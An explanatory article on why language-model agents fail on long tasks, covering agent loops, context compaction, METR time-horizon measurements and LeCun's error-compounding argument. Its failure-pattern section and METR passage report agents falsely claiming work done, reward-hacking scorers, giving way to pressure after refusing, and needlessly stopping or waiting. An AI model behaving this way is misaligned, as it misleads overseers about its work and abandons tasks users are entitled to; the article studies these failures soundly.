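# Brittleness of Language-Model Agents on Long Real-World Tasks

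## What an agent is and what makes a task long

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task by choosing one action at a time and seeing its result. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers, and a few have put them in charge of small shops. The best agents finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person days, while agents running shops have lost money, forgotten what they had done and left their own mistakes uncorrected. Researchers disagree about whether larger and better-trained models will close that gap, partly because "long task" has at least three meanings and people often switch between them.

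### The agent loop

In an agent that keeps a small office shop stocked, for example, a program sends the model a text containing its instructions, a list of tools (an inbox, a stock count, an order form and a notebook) and the date. The model replies with a request to open the inbox. The program opens it and adds the contents, a message from a customer who wants more ginger ale, to the end of the text. It then sends the whole, longer text back, and the model requests the stock count, which shows four cans left. The model next requests an order for 48 cans at 60 cents each. The program places the order and adds the supplier's confirmation, with delivery on Thursday, to the text. The model writes a note about the order, then produces a plain message with no tool request, and the loop stops until something starts it again.

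Real agents work the same way. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the model outputs either a tool call or a final answer, and after each tool call the program appends the result and queries the model again (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a programming example with four rounds. Claude first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third round, and reports in the fourth that they pass.

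The program around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. It supplies the tools, carries out the model's requests, and decides what text the model sees at each step. Choosing the text matters because the model itself keeps no record between calls. The shop agent can take Monday's order into account on Tuesday only if the scaffold has put the order back into the text or the agent looks it up.

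### When the context window fills

Every model has a context window, which limits how long the text can grow. Bolin defines it as the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each result takes up space in the window.

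*Context engineering* (He, 2026) shows how quickly an agent's context can grow. In its example, an agent was asked to compare eight review documents on ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. The context grew from 1,129 tokens on the first call to 166,103 on the second, after the agent had opened four documents at once. Without intervention, it reached 335,279 tokens. A model with a 200,000-token window would have stopped partway. One with a million-token window can continue, but its recall of any one detail tends to get worse as the window fills, an effect engineers call context rot.

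Scaffolds deal with a full context window in several ways. The crudest is to drop the oldest text. Another is to replace old tool results with a marker, which does little harm if the agent can fetch the same file again. Many current scaffolds use compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation so far and the summary replaces the original. In He's demonstration, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced everything before it. The summary kept all three central facts he checked for but lost all three obscure ones, which were figures from appendix tables. He had picked those three expecting to lose them, so the test shows how compaction can lose details but doesn't measure how often this does damage.

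In the shop, a summary might keep "drinks reordered" but lose the 60-cent price or the Thursday delivery. Anthropic warns developers that compaction may also lose specific instructions from early in a conversation, and advises putting lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts into every request. Choosing what to keep is difficult because nobody knows in advance which details a later step will need. One response, described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, is to store the full log of events outside the window so that the agent can reread parts of it, although the agent still has to realise that there is something worth rereading.

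### The agents of 2023

AutoGPT made this design famous. Toran Bruce Richards released it in March 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. A user typed in a goal, and the program had the model split it into subtasks and work through them without further instruction. Users soon found that it got stuck in loops and ran up bills. Developers blamed the loops on its poor record of what it had already tried.

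METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, ran a more careful trial the same year. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to a phishing attack on a student who had consented to it. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced sensible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, but failed when something went wrong. In the phishing task, one agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, wrote an email tailored to that person, and then repeatedly clicked the wrong element on a web host's sign-up page.

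For one of the four agents, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in a loop of this kind. Kinniment and colleagues suspected that small changes to fine-tuning or scaffolding might affect looping, and they thought it unlikely that looping would decrease predictably as models grew. Researchers still dispute how much such failures depend on model size, fine-tuning and scaffolding.

### Human hours, agent steps and calendar days

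METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives the model a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. The time horizon measures difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can run unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent often writes all the code in one go, while a programmer writes a little, runs it and looks something up.

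Another measure is the number of steps. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, count the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish a task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight, including searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and checking out. They use the minimum so that a simple task doesn't count as long just because an agent spends fifty actions failing at it. Other researchers count the steps agents actually take, which gives larger numbers. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran agents through 800 attempts at scientific research projects, which averaged 92.3 steps each.

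A task can also be long in calendar time, meaning the days or months for which an agent is in charge of something. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes the odd problems that appear when an agent has to stay coherent across weeks instead of turns. Most of that time passes between sessions, and Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, says that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Meanwhile, prices change and customers come back expecting what they heard last time.

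One task can be a hundred or more times longer than another by one of the three measures (human time, number of actions and elapsed time) and much shorter by a different one. Suppose the shop agent handles 40 messages a day, each of which needs five actions and would take a person at most five minutes. Another agent spends a morning fixing a software fault in 30 actions, where an expert would have needed eight hours. These numbers are invented but plausible. In human hours, the software fault is about a hundred times longer than any single message. But over a thirty-day assignment, the shop agent takes 6,000 actions, two hundred times as many as the agent that spent a morning on the fault.

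The shop's month falls between one long task and 1,200 short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A truly long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has been tried. Separate workers could answer most of the shop's messages, but a discount promised on the 3rd still binds the shop on the 20th, and the message that arrives on the 20th may not mention it. Such links make the month long, and a score on self-contained tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will handle them.

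### Brittleness and its seven patterns

An agent is brittle if it performs the single steps of a task well but still fails under ordinary length, change or surprise. For example, a brittle agent might read stock counts correctly all week but order the same drinks twice because Monday's order has dropped out of its context window. An agent that cannot read a stock count lacks a basic ability the task requires, which is a different problem from brittleness.

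Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they lengthened tasks by adding subtasks in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots). Success held fairly steady at first and then dropped sharply. A robot agent could reliably move one coloured cube but failed completely at three moves in sequence. The models in their main plots, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, so their breaking points are of limited use for judging the systems of late 2026. The breaking points also varied greatly between settings, which is a reason not to quote any single number of steps as the limit for agents.

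Seven patterns of failure recur in studies of long tasks.

- Forgetting: the agent loses hold of a fact or instruction it once had. The text may have left the context window, or it may still be there without affecting what the agent does. Wang and colleagues give the case of a shopping agent that filters for new goods and, many pages later, puts a refurbished item in the cart.
- Goal drift: the agent gradually departs from the goal it was given, often while still able to state it. A shop agent told to make a profit might spend its second month perfecting a loyalty scheme.
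- Looping: the agent repeats the same or equivalent actions without progress. Repeated waiting counts.
- Unrepaired mistakes: the agent makes an error, fails to notice or fix it, and builds on it. A database agent leaves deleted records in an early table, for instance, and every later total comes out too high.
- Being talked into bad deals: the agent gives way to persuasion or pressure against the interests of whoever it works for. Wang and colleagues recount an incident with OpenClaw, an email-based agent system, in which an agent refused a request several times and then complied under sustained emotional pressure.
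- False reports of work done: the agent announces a result it did not get or a step it did not take. One of the 2023 agents narrated the steps of the phishing task without carrying them out.
- Needless inaction: the agent stops, waits or gives up when something useful was open to it. In 2023 an agent looking up the vote count in Austria's 2022 presidential election decided to wait until the results were out.

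These are descriptions of behaviour, and one run can show several of them. An agent might forget an order, place a duplicate, leave the mistake uncorrected and then report it as a routine restock. Some failures, such as loops, are obvious to anyone watching, but others are much harder to see. Fei and colleagues found agents claiming results that their own code did not produce, which a reader of the final report cannot detect. They also compared two automated judges against human experts. One read only the transcript and caught 63.5% of the failure patterns the experts had marked. The other could also open the code, logs and data files and followed a fixed checklist, and it caught 80.7%. Studies that look only at transcripts or final answers probably undercount the less visible failures.

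### Why comparing generations rarely isolates scaling

In this debate, scaling means moving from one generation of models to the next, with more computing power, data and training. The training includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Giving an old model and a new one the same job would test whether scaling cures brittleness, but other things nearly always change along with the model.

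In a 2023 trial, Kinniment and colleagues compared a pre-release version of GPT-4 with the released one, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further to be helpful and harmless. The released version completed a few more tasks, and they suggested this might be a sign that fine-tuning alone can make a better agent. But the pre-release version had a shorter context window, which could also explain the difference.

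Scaffolds are the larger complication. METR chooses one for each model after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's best performance, but two points on METR's graph may differ in scaffold as well as model. They may also differ in tasks, because METR has enlarged its task suite since the first measurements. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested the choice of scaffold directly, but its token limits complicate the result. Each model had the same allowance whatever the scaffold, 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, and Claude Code and Codex may use tokens faster than the scaffolds METR compared them with. A commenter in the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* summarises the outcome as no significant difference.

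That fits with *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which ran the same models in different scaffolds and found pass rates within 8 percentage points of each other. However, the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, and the agents failed in different ways. Idle loops were associated with one scaffold, OpenCode, for both models tested. So the scaffold may have little effect on whether an agent passes a coding test but a considerable effect on which of the seven patterns it shows. A fall in looping between two generations could therefore be due to changes in the scaffold.

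Fei and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the fault lies in the models, because they saw the same failures in all eight of their pairings of model and scaffold. But six of the models ran in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI, and no model ran in more than one scaffold. The failures are clearly widespread, but this comparison cannot separate a weakness of the models from one that the scaffolds share.

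Occasionally a comparison separates the model's effect from the scaffold's more cleanly. Anthropic noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, and added resets to the scaffold to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem in the same scaffold, so the resets were no longer useful. Since the scaffold hadn't changed, the improvement came from the newer model, though it is unknown whether its size, data or training was responsible.

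## The view that longer tasks are steadily coming within reach

People who expect brittleness to fade would see Opus 4.5, which needed less help from its scaffold than Sonnet 4.5 had, as one small part of a long trend. METR has found that the length of software task that models can finish has doubled every few months since 2019, and that the doubling has recently become faster. On this view, an agent that loses its way on a month-long job today is like an earlier agent on an hour-long job, and the general improvement that made hour-long jobs feasible will eventually make month-long jobs feasible too.

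Supporters and most sceptics share the observation, made in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), that agents can usually manage the single steps of a task but have trouble carrying out a long series of them. The same post said that agents could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant. But if stringing steps together is the weak point, the length of task an agent can finish is a fairly direct test of it, and agents have improved on that test for six years.

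The chart of those results has become the standard evidence for this view. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in *Against the METR graph*, a Transformer article critical of the chart.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though from very different starting levels. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown in much the same way, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow. It has seen no sign of the growth levelling off. Newer models have also earned more in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which an agent must stay coherent for a year.

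### Human times, agent runs and the curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind METR's post, introduced the 50% time horizon. To calculate it for a model, METR needs a set of tasks, the time each task takes a human, and how often the model succeeds.

The version of the task suite that METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They range from software chores that take a person about a second to machine-learning projects that take 20 hours or more. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail.

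METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks, usually around four per task. The professionals get much the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). If nobody succeeded at a task, or nobody tried it, a researcher or outside expert estimates the time.

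The agent then attempts each task six times independently, within limits on tokens and time. METR checks for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task as intended. Software flags suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR corrects the scores where necessary. The published horizon of a model that often reward-hacks therefore depends more on whether reviewers catch these runs.

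The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, METR's formula for the chance of success comes to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. The fraction is one half when t equals h, whatever β is, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the h and β that best match each model's results, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

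### The curve for GPT-5

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025) shared on a web forum in *tdko's Shortform* the same month. These two figures are enough to reconstruct the curve. The odds of success rise from even at 137 minutes to 4 to 1 at 25 minutes, so β is ln 4 divided by ln(137/25), or about 0.815.

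The curve gives GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance of completing a task that would take a person eight hours. Eight hours is 480 minutes, about 3.5 times GPT-5's 50% horizon. Raising 3.5 to the power 0.815 gives 2.78, and 1/(1 + 2.78) is 0.26.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
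| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so GPT-5 has some chance on tasks far beyond its horizon and still fails a noticeable share of five-minute ones. Extending the curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about half a minute, but this estimate is unreliable because the curve fits very short tasks badly. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

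Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found a similar pattern across 26 models when they reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time, where independent chances would have produced about 60%. A 50% horizon therefore largely reflects which tasks a model can do, and chance matters less than the percentage suggests.

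Optimists can use the same arithmetic to estimate when models will manage longer tasks. For the success rate on eight-hour tasks to rise from GPT-5's 26% to 50%, the 50% horizon has to grow 3.5-fold, or 1.8 doublings. That would take about eight months at one doubling every 131 days, METR's figure for models since 2023. Reaching 80% on the same tasks would take almost a year more, because the 50% horizon would have to rise to about 44 hours if the slope of the curve stayed the same.

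### From seven months to 3.6

The first version of the chart, in March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. By August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Greenblatt had seen respectable arguments for much faster growth, perhaps to eight-hour horizons by that summer, and found the absence of a large jump reassuring. Models first reached eight-hour horizons about six months later.

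In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, and measured 14 models again. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks changed rather than because AI progress sped up. On the new suite, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

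The new suite did allow somewhat firmer estimates. The AXRP podcast's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. On the old tasks, METR estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes, and the upper end of the uncertainty range was 4.4 times that. On the new tasks, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes and the upper end was 2.3 times that.

Then the best models began to exceed what the suite could measure. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that it had too few tasks the best models could not do. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. When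 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. That model's result is best read as 16 hours or more, with no useful upper limit.

METR published its next update on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". The new suite has far longer tasks than the old one, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information's account, reports that horizons on the new chart double about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a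 working week. Models did much worse on the tasks that called for judgment.

A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already put the pace at about tenfold a year and forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The author reasoned that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning and could not keep increasing it so fast. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast extends through 2027.

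If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours and its curve is as steep as GPT-5's, it would succeed on about 79% of eight-hour tasks, compared with an estimated 26% for GPT-5. Both assumptions are rough, but optimists are thinking of a change this large in about a year when they call today's brittleness temporary.

People who hold this view also have a reason to expect the pace to hold or increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that in early November METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. That feedback could weaken or run into a bottleneck, but METR did not find a bottleneck.

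### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On January 14, 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has long forecast AI progress, published a prediction for the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra suspected that progress had sped up.

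On March 5, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, withdrew her earlier forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the change to Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because its interval was so wide. She gave more weight to the number of long tasks the model had solved. METR's data had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated human time above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. She thought that after ten more months at that pace, agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours, if that could be measured.

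The working week on the November chart, about 40 hours, is well above the January median and right at the edge of what Cotra then considered likely. It is also less than half of the March guess. The comparison is provisional because the suite had changed in the meantime and a few weeks of the year remained. The January forecast was clearly too low, and the March one may have been too high.

The part of Cotra's post more relevant to brittleness argues that the longer a task is, the more easily it can be split into smaller ones. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because every action depends on the one before. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, though the pieces keep interfering with each other. A month's work often goes faster with a plan and several people, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always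 has to be broken up. Cotra compares such projects to a school maths test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each.

If longer tasks were steadily coming within reach without exception, task length would eventually stop being an obstacle. Agents that could dependably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size. Manager agents would assign work to worker agents, and all of them would keep records good enough that no single agent needed the whole project in its context. Agents are cheap and don't tire, so they could write far more documentation than any human team would tolerate. There are early signs of this. Agents have built a web browser and a C compiler and have ported a large game, all very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than most people had expected.

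Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into smaller pieces will fully work. People on a project gain a lot from an intuitive grasp of the whole that never gets written down, and cutting a six-month project into pieces that don't need that grasp might take two months. Dividing the work also removes the need for one very long memory but makes notes and handovers more important, and these already go wrong on shorter jobs. For example, an agent answering a customer on the 20th can honour a discount offered on the 3rd only if an earlier agent wrote it down and the later one looks it up.

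### How far to trust the measurements

The objections to METR's figures concern how long the tasks take humans, the choice of tasks and the shape of the curve. Some could change a model's estimated horizon by half. The objections do much less to weaken the claim that horizons are growing exponentially.

The evidence is thinnest for tasks of the length that the best models can now complete. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks in the whole suite had a time estimated by an expert rather than measured. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours.

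In March 2026 Alexander Barry, writing for METR, worked out how noisy these times are. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. This noise biases horizons upward, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated, and a model that solves them gets a horizon that is too long. Barry tried to correct for this and cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a correction of zero or 60%. A cruder test, counting every task above eight hours as exactly eight, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

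A model's horizon can also depend heavily on four or five tasks. When Barry left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that fall came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so cheating is probably not the explanation.

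The choice of curve also affects the horizons. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine despite the better record, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Barry also tried around ten other ways of fitting the data, including a curve from survival statistics. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and two in the 80% horizon. The one that best predicted results left out of the fitting gave every model the same slope, which lends some support to using GPT-5's slope for later models.

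METR has made at least one clear error in its horizon estimates. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty that flattened the curves, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Nguyen and Fithian went further and dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They fitted a single spline, a flexible curve, for all the models. The curve is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, because tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for an AI. Elsewhere it rises in a nearly straight line. Improving from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

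This mainly affects the GPT-4 era. The new fit moves some models with METR horizons between two and 15 minutes outside METR's confidence intervals, but it barely changes the results for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty may not keep rising in the same way for tasks longer than 30 hours. It could flatten again, so that horizons shoot up without much real improvement, or it could rise steeply. METR's November figure of about a working week is in that range.

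Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a broader version of the same worry in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis argues that calling AI improvement exponential requires a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is on a thermometer, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. This is a good reason not to call a model with twice the horizon twice as capable. It has less force against the narrower claim that agents will soon finish month-long software tasks, because hours of human work are a meaningful measure even without a theory of capability.

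The most recent check, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026), tested how much all the uncertainty about human times affects the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed far more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the growth rate stays the same.

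An error that changes with task length could distort the growth trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, though this can't be tested with the public data. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the chart would understate recent growth. Overestimating the times for long tasks, the problem Barry raises, would have the opposite effect.

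In the harshest recent criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) accepts the benchmark results but disputes what people infer from them. The paper compares horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own researchers use AI. For the best models of September 2026, Naam reconstructed a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, against about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine in Google's. The 26.7 hours is Naam's conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and not a METR measurement. That conversion could be well off, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred to close the gap. A more likely explanation is that the tasks differ, because researchers give agents messy requests from the middle of a project, while METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained.

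The trend is thus much more certain than any single point on it. Horizons on tasks like METR's have been growing exponentially, and no reanalysis so far has overturned this. The current level is uncertain by a factor of about two, and how it translates to other work is even less certain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can use those checks for training.

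### What a time horizon does not mean

METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any intellectual task a person can do in two hours, because its test suite is mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes professionals who have never seen the project before, so a "two-hour task" is two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who knew the code might need far less time. An eight-hour horizon is therefore much less than a day of an experienced employee's work. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and agents did worse on the messier tasks even within METR's original suite. They did worse again when people judged their work as a whole.

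Most importantly, the horizon does not measure how long an agent can be left alone. A model with a 40-hour horizon may need less than a day for a task that takes a person 40 hours, while an agent running a shop may work for a month without facing a task that would take a person more than an hour.

The invented shop receives 1,200 messages a month, each of which would take a person five minutes to handle. If GPT-5's curve applied to such messages, which is doubtful, a 94% success rate would leave about 75 mishandled. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the same slope would mishandle about eight. That great improvement would be nearly all that matters in METR's suite, where every run starts afresh and a failure in one task cannot affect the next. In the shop, a wrong order or a careless promise remains in effect until somebody corrects it.

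## The view that errors compound and language prediction cannot cure it

An agent's chances depend on how many actions it takes as well as on how good each one is, because uncorrected mistakes persist. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, based the best-known argument against language models on this point. He presented it on March 24, 2023, at New York University's public debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* He then repeated it in a Twitter thread, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces.

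### The formula

Today's language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce one token at a time and each token depends on those before it. LeCun pictures every possible answer as a path through a branching tree, in which only some paths are correct. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the correct paths. If e is the same for every token, if errors are independent, and if no later token can lead back, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

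P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

LeCun granted that training could make e smaller, but held that it could never remove the problem. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), his slides for a Harvard lecture, he called autoregressive models doomed and the flaw "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), notes on a talk he gave that May, he predicted that such models would have a very short shelf life. He spoke of five years, which have not yet passed.

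The same arithmetic applies if the steps are an agent's actions. With a 1% chance of error per step, an agent has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

| Chance of error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 6,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero | 69 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.2% | 693 steps |
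| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 55% | 6,931 steps |

Cutting the error rate per step, e, tenfold lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. That chance falls to a given level P after ln P / ln(1 − e) steps, and ln(1 − e) is very close to −e when e is small.

The hypothetical shop agent, which takes 6,000 actions a month, would need an error rate of about one in 8,700 to have an even chance of completing a month without error, and one in 600,000 to have a 99% chance. Few human shopkeepers would meet either standard. They stay in business because they catch and correct most of their mistakes, which the formula does not allow for.

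### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts that exponential decline follows from three assumptions (a constant error rate, independent errors and no repair), but disputes how this result is used. Whether a real agent meets those assumptions is an empirical question.

LeCun has been fairly open about one of these assumptions, that errors are independent. He called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The Harvard slide from the same month left it out. By September 2025 his slides included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

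The result can change a great deal if errors are not independent. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and has a 2% chance of error per step on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but its success rate is 57% instead of 37% over 100 steps, and still 50% over 1,000. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks look more like this mixture than like a constant error rate, since it either always passed or always failed most tasks of similar length. A constant error rate per minute of human work, set to match GPT-5's 50% horizon, would give it a 9% chance of success on an eight-hour task, well below the 26% on METR's fitted curve. Human minutes are only a rough proxy for an agent's steps, but the formula seems to underestimate success on long tasks.

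Errors can also depend on each other in a way that helps LeCun's case. When Fridman asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun said no. He argued that fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the rest is too varied for any training set to cover, and a model may respond to it with nonsense. An agent's own mistake can put it in a situation that its training didn't cover. For example, if the shop agent notes that an order went through when it didn't, every later step relies on the wrong stock level. A participant in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* replied that text unlike the training data need not be incoherent or false. That is true, and we again need measurements to know how often such text goes wrong.

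An agent's ability to recover from errors matters even more than whether those errors are independent. Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a model that has two states, on course and off course. At each step, an agent on course leaves it with probability e, and an agent off course returns with probability r. In the long run, the agent spends a share r / (e + r) of its time on course, regardless of the task's length. With a 1% chance of error and a 10% chance of repair per step, that share is 91%. LeCun's formula, which leaves out repair, gives a 37% chance of being on course after 100 steps and almost no chance after 1,000.

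Some errors can't be repaired, though, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. If one error in ten is irreparable, the agent has a 0.1% chance of making such an error at each step, and its chance of avoiding one over 1,000 steps is back to 37%. The exponential model therefore applies to errors that nobody repairs, and success depends on how many of its mistakes an agent notices and undoes. Miranda proposed using systems with a strict checker, such as the proof language Lean, to test which model better fits success at different lengths, but reported no results.

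### Whether training can push the error rate low enough

LeCun and his critics agree that the error rate e falls with training. If the formula held exactly, time horizons doubling every few months would mean that e was halving at the same pace. The formula sets no lower limit on e above zero, and an agent with a finite task only needs e to be small enough.

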